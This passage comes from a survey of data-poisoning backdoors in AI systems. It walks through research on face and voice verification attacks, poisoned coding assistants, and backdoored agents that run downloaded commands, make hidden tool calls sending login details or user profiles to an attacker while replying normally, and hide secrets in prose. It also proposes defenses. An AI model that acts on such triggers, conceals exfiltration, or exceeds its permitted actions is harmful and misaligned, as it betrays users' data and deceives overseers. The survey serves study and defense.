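| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of internal activity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic before correction, but they also made every correction work better. The strong steering that produced the 2.6 also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the posts' share rose above 10%, their benefit began to shrink.

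These were small models, and the best amount may be different for large ones. Still, the result suggests that filling the web with insults is a poor way to make chatbots abusive, because preference tuning may then remove the abuse more easily. This doesn't apply to triggered abuse, since post-training can't correct a behaviour that never appears during it.

Other research suggests that the value of filtering depends on what the developer wants to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological weapons kept that knowledge out of a model even when people later tampered with the model. The paper contrasts this with two studies of toxic and harmful text, in which filtering sometimes left models easier to attack after safety training. A likely reason is that a model can't easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never read, but it can assemble an insult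 from ordinary words. A model also needs to recognise toxic text to reject it, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites two studies in which models trained on less toxic data were worse at this.

Some researchers rewrite unsafe text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using a model to add context about why a statement is dangerous or misleading, which produced more than 100 billion tokens of training text. But rewriting can work less well than filtering. In a medical test in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), two kinds of attack got unsafe answers 31% and 43% of the time from a model trained on filtered data, and 43% and 62% of the time from one trained on simply rewritten data. Adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut these rates to 8% and 2%.

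The strongest evidence for filtering comes from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) finds that unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe training images, and that removing them barely reduces image quality. Filtering seems worthwhile for these models but isn't sufficient, because models trained without any unsafe images still produced some unsafe ones, and later fine-tuning on entirely safe images increased the rate.

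Filters can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Zhang and colleagues cite a warning that crude rules may erase the experiences of marginalised groups, for instance by removing accounts of racist abuse, which often have to quote the abuse.

### Who is harmed, and how soon anyone notices

Users who ask for advice are at greater risk from a malicious model than from a rude one, because harmful advice can be harder to recognise than an insult. When a user told the model trained on insecure code that they were bored, it suggested looking for expired medicines that might make them feel woozy, which a teenager might take as a friendly idea.

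Triggered abuse can single out a group. If the trigger is the name of a religion or a small town, most people who mention it will be followers of that religion or residents of that town. The chatbot would be hostile to them but polite to everyone else, so they might have trouble getting anyone to believe them.

When a model stops refusing harmful requests, it mainly harms people outside the conversation, such as the mayor in the experiment. How much danger a backdoor adds depends on what the attacker could do without one. Criminals can already try jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, or retrain a freely available model to comply. A backdoor that turns off refusals is therefore most useful to them in a powerful commercial model that resists ordinary jailbreaks.

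The company that runs the chatbot bears the blame, no matter who poisoned it. Microsoft said it had been attacked, but it still had to withdraw Tay, apologise and take full responsibility.

Open abuse at least comes to light quickly. If a share $q$ of conversations contains the trigger, and the payload appears in a share $s$ of those, the average number of conversations up to and including the first abusive one is:

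$$
n = \frac{1}{q \times s}
$$

Open abuse needs no trigger, so $q = 1$. If a chatbot were abusive in 1% of conversations, the first case would appear after about 100 conversations. If the abuse instead needed a trigger that came up in one conversation in a million and worked 90% of the time, the first case would appear after about 1.1 million. The user might report it, but the company's staff could not reproduce it unless they happened to include the trigger. Such a report is unlikely with a refusal backdoor, because the person who types the trigger is usually the attacker.

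## Backdoors that let an intruder past a login or identity check

An attacker can't get past an ordinary password check by planting documents on the web, because the check doesn't depend on training data. When someone logs in, the server runs the typed password through a fixed formula and compares the result with the one it stored when the user chose the password. An intruder can still steal or guess a password.

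The authentication bypass that OWASP warns of is possible only where a learned model plays some part in the decision. The model may be the identity check itself, as in face or voice recognition. It may be a coding assistant that writes the program that does the checking. Or it may decide which emails, files and requests get past a company's defences.

### How a face or voice check decides

A camera or microphone never records exactly the same face or voice twice, so these systems accept anything that is close enough. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, describe the usual steps for voices. A developer first trains a model on recordings of many people. The model learns to convert each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings of the same person. A customer then enrols by speaking a few phrases, and the system stores the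 average of their lists, $v$. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the system converts the new recording $x$ and accepts it if:

$$
s(f(x), v) > T
$$

Here $f$ is the model, $s$ measures how similar two lists are, and $T$ is the threshold. Raising $T$ keeps out more strangers but also turns away more genuine customers. Face checks work in much the same way.

Suppose a bank's face check wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, and an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes it accept 90% of strangers who wear a certain pair of glasses. If a share $q$ of the bank's test photos show those glasses, the test will measure this rate of wrong acceptances:

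$$
(1 - q) \times 0.0001 + q \times 0.9
$$

The system would let in 90 of every 100 intruders who wore the glasses, but testing it on photos of strangers would not reveal this. In a test with 100,000 such photos and none of these glasses, the system accepts about 10, the same as before the attack. If one photo happened to show the right glasses, the expected number would rise to 10.9, and nobody would notice.

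A stricter threshold may not keep an intruder out, because a poisoned model can rate the trigger as an excellent match. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counted a similarity above 0.75 as a match. In one of its heavily poisoned voice models, the typical similarity between the trigger and the enrolled customers' voices was close to 1, the highest possible score.

### Glasses as a key

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, imagined an employee who wants a door camera to mistake them for a colleague with access to more rooms. The researchers took about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos and trained a model to name the person in each one. To poison the training data, they pasted the same glasses onto photos of various faces and labelled them all with the name of the person to be impersonated.

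After they added 57 such images, the model identified about 90% of faces with those glasses as the target, counting only matches with more than 85% confidence. On ordinary photos, its accuracy was 97.5% to 98%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor.

The 57 images made up less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the attack was easier to notice than that percentage suggests. The average person had only about 470 images, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the images with the target's name. The training software also drew the same number of images for each person in every round, so photos of other people did not dilute the poison.

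A second version of the attack needed only five poisoned images, all made from one photo of a face. In all ten trials, the model mistook every test image of that face for the target. But the test images were variations of the same photo, so the task was easier than recognising the attacker at the door on another day.

Real glasses gave mixed results. The researchers photographed five friends wearing them, each from five angles. With 40 poisoned images, sunglasses worked from every angle for two of the five. For the other three, they still failed from some angles with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses worked less well, probably because they cover less of the face.

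*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) tested real objects as triggers more thoroughly. The researchers took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers with and without seven items, including stickers, a bandana and clip-on earrings. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the items worked as triggers at least 98% of the time on one model, but the earrings worked only 69% of the time. The models relied most on the centre of the face, so an object at its edge was a poor trigger. Four leading defences failed, mainly because they depend on poisoned and clean images producing different activity inside the model, which didn't happen with real objects.

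*Trembling triggers* (2020) argues that a backdoor's practical risk depends on how well it tolerates small changes in its trigger. Earlier experiments had mostly used identical triggers in training and in the attack, but an intruder can't control the lighting at a door or the exact angle of a camera.

### Why a login is harder to fool than a list of names

The face models in these experiments chose a name from a fixed list, a task called identification. The target was on the list, so an attacker could use poisoned examples to link the glasses to the target's name. A bank usually needs verification instead, checking whether a new face or voice matches one particular customer. That customer usually isn't in the training data, so the attacker has no name to put on the poisoned examples.

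Zhai and colleagues found a way around this for voices. They sorted the speakers in the training data into 20 groups with similar voices and added a different faint tone to some of each group's recordings. To impersonate a customer, they played all 20 tones in turn, hoping that the customer's voice resembled one of the groups. This got them past the check for 45% to 63.5% of customers, depending on the model and dataset. A limit on attempts would block most of these attacks. If only one tone worked for each vulnerable customer, a bank that allowed three tries would cut the 63.5% to about 10%.

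Guo and colleagues needed only one trigger, a synthetic voice that resembled as many speakers as possible. They mixed it into every speaker's recordings, and training on these recordings made the models treat the trigger as more similar to all of the speakers. They tested the trigger on 310 people who were not in the training data. With 15% of the audio poisoned, six models accepted it as the voice of about 70% to 100% of these people. The trigger also worked more than 60% of the time on average when played over a phone call.

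Part of that success did not come from poisoning, since two of the six models accepted the trigger for more than half of the people before they were poisoned. Poisoning raised the rate from 52% to 88% in one and from 64% to 80% in the other. The model with the 100% success rate was the most sensitive to the amount of poison, and its rate fell to zero when less than 9% of the audio was poisoned. Two models that had almost never accepted the trigger when clean accepted it about 40% of the time when 1% of the audio was poisoned, which is better evidence that a small amount can work.

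Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, compared identification and verification, using clicks like those of a pen or keyboard as triggers. They trained on a much larger set of 5,994 speakers. In identification, one click made the model name the chosen speaker 97.5% of the time. In verification, the attack's success rate was mostly below 20%. The rate exceeded 90% for several customers whose voices closely resembled a speaker in the training data, but such pairs were rare, and the attack failed on some of them too. They also tried the grouping method on this dataset, without success.

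The threshold was also lenient. With no attack, the system had an error rate of about 2.4%, so it accepted roughly one stranger in 42. A bank that accepted only one stranger in 10,000 would probably also stop more of the attempts that used the trigger.

The newest voice attack, *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), is harder to hear. Its trigger is a very slight delay of some frequencies in a recording relative to others. This hardly changes how the speech sounds, and the error rate of transcription software rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. Cleaning the audio by removing the higher frequencies did not solve the problem. Two of the three models could then identify ordinary speakers only about 13% of the time, while the trigger still worked more than 96% of the time. But the study tested only whether models could identify which of 251 known speakers was talking, so it doesn't show that the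 attack would get an intruder into a bank account.

| Study | Task | Poisoned data | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Name one of 1,283 faces | 57 images, under 0.01% | About 90% |
| Wenger and colleagues, 2020 | Name one of 10 faces | 25% | 98% to 100% for six objects on one model |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2020 | Verify a new voice | 15% | 45% to 63.5%, trying 20 triggers |
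| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | Verify a new voice | 15% | About 70% to 100% |
| Fortier and colleagues, 2025 | Name one of 5,994 voices | 0.85% | 97.5% |
| Fortier and colleagues, 2025 | Verify a new voice | 16.6%, shared among 20 triggers | Mostly under 20% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2026 | Name one of 251 voices | 5% | 94.7% to 99.7% |

### Attacking one part of a face system

A face recognition system often uses several models. One finds the face in the picture, another may check that it belongs to a live person and not a photograph, and a third converts it into numbers for matching. Across 20 combinations of models and 15 attacks, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) found in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* that a backdoor in a single model can be enough to bypass the entire system. A company that buys its models from different suppliers therefore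 has to trust all of them.

An attacker may target the live-person check because it stops intruders from passing a face check by holding up a photo. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, hid features of one fake face inside normal-looking pictures of live people. A live-person check trained on these pictures accepted that fake as a live person in up to 100% of tests.

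The attack required replacing 50% to 60% of the live images to reach a 100% success rate, and in a harder test it worked only 43% of the time even with 80% replaced. Passing the live-person check also isn't enough to log in, because the fake face has to match an enrolled customer.

### Access, harm and second factors

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could access the training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls such attacks "far from feasible" because outsiders often know nothing about the system they want to poison. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) notes that most earlier face attacks assumed some control over the model.

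Chen and colleagues considered an insider, such as someone on the team that collects and labels photos, who could easily add a few dozen images. Guo and colleagues suggest that an outsider could publish a free dataset of voices that companies lack, such as those of speakers with a particular accent, and wait for a company to use it. Both routes are plausible, but neither study tested its route on a real company.

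Guo and colleagues name several large banks that use voice checks for telephone customers. An attacker who got past such a check could empty a customer's account or change the password. A single trigger that works for most customers would be especially dangerous, because the attacker could use it on one account after another without a recording of anyone's voice.

A second factor greatly reduces this risk if it doesn't depend on the same model. Suppose the bank also asks for a random six-digit code from the customer's phone and allows three guesses. For an intruder who has the trigger but not the phone, the chance of getting in is:

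$$
0.9 \times \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0000027
$$

That is about one in 370,000. The protection disappears if the bank lets callers register a new phone after passing only the voice check. The bank can prevent this with a fixed rule, such as never letting a caller change a phone number or pay a new recipient on a voice match alone.

Owners can also search a suspect model for its trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) tests a method that suggests likely objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The real trigger was among its top five suggestions 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying objects one by one. This could help an investigator, but a model that passes the search may still have a backdoor.

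### Coding assistants that write weak checks

Data poisoning could compromise even a password check that doesn't use AI itself, because programmers now often use AI to write such code. A poisoned coding assistant could put a backdoor in the login code, and the backdoor would remain in the finished program even if the company stopped using the assistant.

*You Autocomplete Me* (2020) demonstrated this on tools that suggest code as a programmer types. The attacker picks a security decision that programmers make, then plants example files that always use an insecure option. One such option is ECB, an outdated encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks. If a website encrypted its users' passwords this way with one key, a thief who copied the database could see which users had the same password without decrypting anything.

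In almost all cases, fine-tuning the model on poisoned files raised its confidence in the insecure option from 0–20% to 30–100%. The insecure option nearly always appeared among the top five suggestions. The model's other suggestions stayed about as accurate as before. The attacker could also aim the bad advice at particular developers.

Later attacks made the poison harder to find. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) belongs to a line of work that hides insecure code in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program, which scanners looking for dangerous code may ignore. Another team used a language model to rewrite the insecure code so that scanners would miss it. A later section covers *Sleeper Agents*, in which a model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year.

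These attacks have a practical weakness, because the trigger has to appear in the programmer's own work. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) solved this by using code style as the trigger. Many software projects require one of a few standard layouts, which automatic tools apply, so a programmer who follows the rules activates the backdoor without typing anything unusual. Of the 100 popular Python projects they examined, 68 enforced a style.

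Tran and colleagues poisoned a coding model with 32 billion parameters so that it wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of triggered cases. The model's scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 6%. They also planted four other kinds of flaw. None of the five is specific to logins, but some can let an intruder past one. For example, a login page that passes a visitor's input straight to its database may let someone in without a valid password.

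The attacker in this study has to fine-tune an open model and upload it to a sharing site as a secure coding assistant. This is closer to the tampered models covered earlier than to poisoning somebody else's training data. The result provides little evidence about whether an outsider could do the same to a commercial assistant.

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) argues that poisoning is a clumsy way to get insecure code into a program. The attacker needs some control over the training data, cleaning the data can remove the poison, and the planted behaviour can't change afterwards. The paper proposes taking over the programmer's browser or user account instead. Making poisoning look weak helps the paper's case for its own method, but an attacker who could already take over a browser or account would have little reason to poison a model.

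### What code review can catch

Insecure suggestions do harm only if programmers accept them. *TrojanPuzzle* assumes they will do so with little checking, and cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote code with more security flaws than people without one.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) studied developers who were given poisoned coding tools. Most of those whose tool wrote whole pieces of code failed to produce a secure program. Those who used a completion tool were less affected because they often copied their first draft from the internet and ignored the tool's suggestions, but one still accepted ECB, an insecure encryption mode, without question while trying to fix an error. Developers who understood the security risks and knew that assistants can be wrong were more likely to review the code carefully.

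The chance that one triggered suggestion leaves a hole in the finished program is:

$$
P(\text{hole}) = w \times a \times m
$$

Here $w$ is the chance that the assistant writes insecure code, $a$ the chance that the programmer accepts it, and $m$ the chance that reviewers miss it. If $w$ is 95%, programmers accept half of the bad suggestions, and reviewers miss a fifth of those, then each suggestion has a 9.5% chance of leaving a hole in the finished code. Over 20 independent suggestions, the chance of at least one hole is $1 - 0.905^{20}$, or about 86%. Review therefore helps a lot with each piece of code, but a large project still gives the attacker many chances.

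Tran and colleagues report that their attack withstands one kind of automatic scanning of the finished code. However, they used another scanner, CodeQL, to pick the vulnerable programs for their poisoned dataset, so a company that ran CodeQL on its own code should catch many flaws of the same types.

A backdoor mostly harms the customers of whoever runs the program, and the attacker still has to find out which program contains it. The simplest protection is a rule that programmers must use a well-tested login library, so that the coding assistant never writes that part. Companies can also have their build software reject outdated encryption, whoever suggested it. A second login factor helps if a separate service checks it before releasing any data, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can reach the database without using the login page.

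### Filters and agents that decide what gets through

Poisoning a spam or malware filter could help an intruder get past a login, even though the filter doesn't check anyone's identity. If the filter lets through an email with a fake login page, an employee may type in a real password, which the intruder can use. A malicious attachment could steal the same password from the employee's computer.

Filters need regular retraining because spam and malware keep changing, and some of the new examples come from attackers. In a hypothetical case, an attacker controls hundreds of email accounts, sends them harmless newsletters that all contain the same unusual phrase, and marks the newsletters as wanted. After retraining, the filter might treat the phrase as a sign of safe email, so the attacker puts it in a phishing message.

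In the closest experiment, by Wan and colleagues, a poisoned classifier labelled abuse as acceptable when it mentioned a fictional spy. If an email filter were just as vulnerable, about 928 of every 1,000 phishing emails with the trigger would get through. But real filters also use the sender's address and past behaviour, so the figure may not apply to them. Chen and colleagues list spam filtering and malware detection among the security uses of deep learning, but they tested only face recognition.

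Fixed rules help here because they apply whatever score the filter gives. For example, a mail server can refuse every attachment that contains a program. A second factor also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password, unless the employee also enters the code on the fake page.

Language-model agents that approve requests could do more damage. Suppose a company lets an agent reset passwords for locked-out employees. A backdoored agent might require proof of identity from everyone except people who mention a certain project. If the agent can also register a new phone, the intruder gets the second factor as well as the password.

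The evidence for this scenario is indirect. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made agents run commands (covered in a later section), and *SilentCall* planted one that made them issue hidden tool calls. These experiments make it plausible that a trigger could also produce an approval, but neither tested this. An attacker who can send messages to the agent may try prompt injection first, since it requires no access to training data. Poisoning becomes more attractive if the agent is good at ignoring injected instructions.

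The safest design gives the agent no power to approve a password reset by itself. The agent can collect the details and refuse bad requests, while an ordinary program sends a confirmation to the employee's registered phone and changes the password only after a reply. A poisoned agent could still recommend the wrong person, but that person couldn't get in without a reply from the employee's phone.

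### Whether an intruder has done this

Neither OWASP's entry nor any of the studies in this section documents a real intruder who got past a login because of poisoned data. The backdoored face models, voice models and coding assistants are laboratory demonstrations (grade A in Matsuoka's scheme), and the scenario in which an agent approves an intruder's request is still a hypothesis (grade D).

A real case could easily go unrecognised. A bank's records would show a customer who passed the voice check, and a hole in a login program would look like a programmer's mistake. To prove poisoning, an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it works on the model, and trace it to planted training data. Few companies would do all this to explain a single fraudulent payment.

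Intruders also have easier options that don't require poisoning the training data. Guo and colleagues list several ways to fool a voice check, such as replaying a recording of the customer or converting the attacker's voice into the customer's. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes attacking face checks with artificial faces designed to resemble as many people as possible. The attacker buys access to the commercial face recognition service that the target uses, which companies often name publicly. With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces fooled the systems more often than ordinary strangers' faces did.

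## Backdoors that leak data or run commands

A backdoored chat model given a password can only print it, usually to the person who typed it in. An agent with the same backdoor could send the password to an attacker's server or run a program that searches the rest of the computer. The danger depends on which tools the surrounding software gives the model, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line.

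Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before an agent can leak data. In logical notation, where $\wedge$ means "and":

$$
\text{leak} = S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R
$$

A backdoored agent can leak data only when it has access to a secret ($S$), the trigger appears ($T$), the agent has the authority to act ($A$), it has an open route to the outside ($E$), and someone at the other end can receive and decode the data ($R$). Suppose a charity lets an agent read its donor records and search the whole web. If the agent has a backdoor, only the trigger is missing. If the charity lets the agent contact only three approved websites, the agent has no open route to the outside ($E$), and the records do not leak.

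Plain text can still carry a small leak. Matsuoka describes the TrojanStego experiment, in which models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking prose. The intended reader recovered them with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% by comparing three outputs. But 32 bits is only about four typed characters, and someone has to put the text where the attacker can read it.

### A command backdoor from pretraining text

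Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining data could make a finished agent run commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean post-training, consisting of supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, preference tuning for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about these later stages, including the format of the agent's instructions.

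The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The model learns only the command and the address, so the attacker can replace the program at any time without changing the model.

The researchers tried two triggers. The first was a string of characters that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The second was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so an employee could activate the backdoor with a routine request, and the attacker would not need access to the machine.

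The table shows how often the agents produced the payload after all post-training, with 0.1% poison. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary path, single try | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
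| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from three small models. Results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary path, the 32-try success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. *ToxScreen* found no consistent trend with size for other backdoors.

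The ordinary path was probably also tested on easier tasks. Its prompts were for setup tasks, where downloading and running an installation script is a normal step. The prompts with the rare string were for unrelated tasks such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

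The poison caused the behaviour, since models trained without it never produced the attacker's command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. The backdoor worked just as well on file paths that were not in the poison, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

### Stating a rule works better than acting it out

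Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and an assistant replied with the payload. Others mentioned the rule linking the trigger to the payload as if it were an established fact about a computer system, in the style of a manual page, a forum answer or a programmer's note about a change.

In the largest model, the stated rule produced the rates in the table, 92.7% for the ordinary path and 10.5% for the rare string, while imitation conversations produced 3.2% and 0.0%. The researchers suggest that imitation teaches a habit of replying, which thousands of clean conversations then overwrite. In their account, the model treats a stated rule as knowledge, and clean post-training teaches the agent how to use its tools without correcting that knowledge.

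This is bad news for anyone filtering the data, because a fake conversation has a recognisable format and a dull technical note does not.

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. Before post-training, the largest model produced the payload at least once for 30.2% of the prompts with the ordinary path. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 92.0%, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. It learned that format from the clean examples, which enabled it to act on the planted rule.

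The backdoor did not make the agents worse at clean command-line tasks, though all of them, poisoned or not, were weak by current standards. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models started the command correctly 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

The researchers also never ran the payload on a computer. They searched each output for the attacker's command and had another AI model judge whether a sample of those commands would work. It rated 98.5% of the sampled commands as working for the ordinary path and 93.7% for the rare string. On a real machine, a request for the user's permission or a block on unknown addresses could still stop the command.

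### What one success in 32 tries means

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is. An attack that worked in 8% of independent tries would score $1 - 0.92^{32}$, or about 93%. The measured single-try rate was 50.9% for the ordinary path, so this backdoor is far stronger than one could conclude from the 32-try figure alone. The single-try rate for the rare string was 1.8%, or about one try in 56.

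The single-try rates also reveal that the tries were not independent. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance on each try, the payload would have appeared at least once for a much larger share of prompts than it did:

$$
1 - 0.982^{32} \approx 0.44
$$

The measured share was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in about a tenth of the prompts. On those prompts, the agent produced the payload in roughly 17% of tries ($1.8 / 10.5$), and on the rest it never did in 32 tries. Successes were also uneven on the ordinary path, though less so. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing the payload on each try, failure in all 32 tries would have been almost impossible, yet 7.3% of prompts never produced it.

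Repeating one request may therefore never work for an attacker, but an attacker whose trigger appears in many different requests will eventually reach a vulnerable one. An employee who makes one request faces the single-try risk.

### How much poison the backdoor needed

At the 0.1% rate, the poison was about half a million short documents, whereas the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, totaling 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, mostly with one training run per amount. The table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

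| Trigger | Poison rate | Documents | Tokens | Single try | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.1% | About 500,000 | 100 million | 3.96% | 20.0% |
| Rare string | 0.01% | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Rare string | 0.0005% | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary path | 0.00005% | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates in the top row are higher than the averages given earlier because they come from the most successful of the three runs.

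The 0.0005% dose had slightly more tokens than the 250-document dose and ten times as many documents. At 0.0005%, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, but the command backdoor worked in about one try in 1,400. With 250 documents, the command backdoor never worked at any of the three model sizes. Those documents were much shorter than the ones Souly and colleagues used, so the comparison isn't exact, but a few hundred documents evidently aren't enough for every kind of backdoor.

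Cutting the number of poisoned documents from 50,000 to 2,500 seems to have made the attack slightly more successful, which the researchers attribute to chance. Less poison also coincided with a stronger effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens. With 50,000 poisoned documents, it produced the payload for 20.8% of prompts containing the rare string, compared with an average of 4.0% for models of the same size with about ten times as much poison. Single runs like these can show that a given amount of poison can create a backdoor, but not how the backdoor's strength depends on that amount.

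Even a rate of 0.07% could matter for a popular agent. If that rate held for 100,000 agents that read a web page containing the trigger, about 70 would try to run the attacker's program. Each attempt could compromise a computer, while a chatbot that produced gibberish at the same rate would only be a nuisance.

Getting the larger dose into the training data would be hard. At the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, planting half a million documents would take about 380 million attempts. An attacker could publish pages on their own websites instead, but half a million pages that all mention the same unfamiliar address would be easier to notice than 250. Hu and colleagues assumed that all the poison got in, and they tested only a fixed command. Nobody knows whether pretraining poison could plant a payload that adapts to the computer it runs on.

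### Agents that act without telling the user

Attackers who can poison fine-tuning data, or who train the agent themselves, have succeeded much more often. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, a 2024 experiment on agents that operated a computer, browsed websites and shopped online. Depending on the task, the trigger made the agent download a malicious program, click a harmful part of a page or buy a product the attacker chose. The attacks worked more than 85% of the time and mostly survived further training on clean data. They required no more than 500 poisoned examples, but those made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main tests, a share that an outsider could hardly achieve.

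According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the trigger could be in the user's request or in something the agent comes across while working. A shopper might therefore activate the backdoor just by sending the agent to a website that contains the trigger.

*SilentCall* also hides the attack from the user. Its agents behave normally until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. From then on, when a request requires a tool, the agent makes the correct tool call and another that sends login details to the attacker. The extra call appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the reply to the user never mentioned it. The agent needed no separate training to conceal the call, because the replies in its training examples never referred to it and the agent learned to write similar ones.

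A user who reads only the conversation would see a correct answer to the request. The user or the company would need a record of the tool calls to notice the theft.

This backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent also made the extra call on ordinary requests, which would make discovery far more likely.

### Reading and sending a user's stored details

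Many assistants keep notes about a user from one session to the next. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built agents that steal these notes. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open model, uploads it to a sharing site as a specialist assistant for some group, and waits for people in that group to install it. The researchers chose livestreamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI as the target groups.

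The trigger is a combination of up to five terms that such users would naturally type, for example the names of two programs that livestreamers use. When a request contains all the terms, the agent looks up the user's stored details, which may include a name, a location and contact information. It then encodes them in a request to the attacker's server that looks like a web search. The server returns useful material on the topic, so the user still gets a helpful answer.

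Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The agents looked up the details and sent them out in 94% to 99% of triggered requests, depending on the model and the trigger. With triggers of two or three words, fewer than 0.3% of general requests set off the backdoor by accident. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

The attacker's server can also steer the conversation. If it still lacks the user's location, for example, it might return a factual remark that internet speeds vary by region, which prompts the agent to ask where the user lives. Zhang and Pei estimate that five such exchanges would reveal nearly eight of the ten details in a typical profile. They calculated this from single-exchange results and call it an upper bound, because they assume that the user answers every question and stays on the subject.

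Existing filters did little to stop the theft because they examined content coming back from the web, not the outgoing request that contained the stolen details.

All the user profiles were invented and the tools ran in a sealed test environment, so this is laboratory evidence (grade A in Matsuoka's scheme). The attack also required a lot of training, with 2,500 examples for each combination of trigger words. It depends on a careless set-up in which one agent can both read private notes and contact any internet address. Zhang and Pei argue that such set-ups are common among people who run open models themselves. Large hosted services that restrict which addresses an agent can contact are less exposed.

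If a carer installed such an assistant, it might leak the patient's details as well as the carer's, since the stored notes would probably describe both.

### Base models that trap private training data

Some backdoors leak data even when the model has no access to tools. An attacker publishes a tampered base model, a company fine-tunes it on private records, and the attacker later recovers those records from the fine-tuned model.

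Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, did this by editing a model's weights to create what they call data traps. Each trap is a small part of the network that stays inactive until a suitable training example $x$ comes along. Training then adjusts the trap's weights $w$ and its bias $b$ (a single number added to its input). For one adjustment of step size $\eta$ with an error signal $g$, the changes are $\Delta w = -\eta g x$ and $\Delta b = -\eta g$. Someone who knows the original values can divide one change by the other:

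$$
\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta b} = \frac{-\eta g\,x}{-\eta g} = x
$$

The attacker recovers the training example itself. The difficult part was keeping the example intact, because a normal fine-tuning run makes thousands of further adjustments to the model's weights. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed each backdoor to deactivate permanently once it has captured data.

The researchers recovered dozens of training examples from two well-known models, BERT for text and ViT for images. The images were greyscale but recognisable, and some of the short questions used to train BERT were recovered almost word for word. The traps made the models less accurate, and the researchers reported only training runs in which the model had not broken down. The attacker also had to read the finished model's weights, which a company that keeps its model private would not allow. When they could only send questions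 to the model, the researchers could rebuild training images only from a much simpler network.

A narrower attack used only questions to determine with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic for a certain disease fine-tuned the model on its patients' files, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

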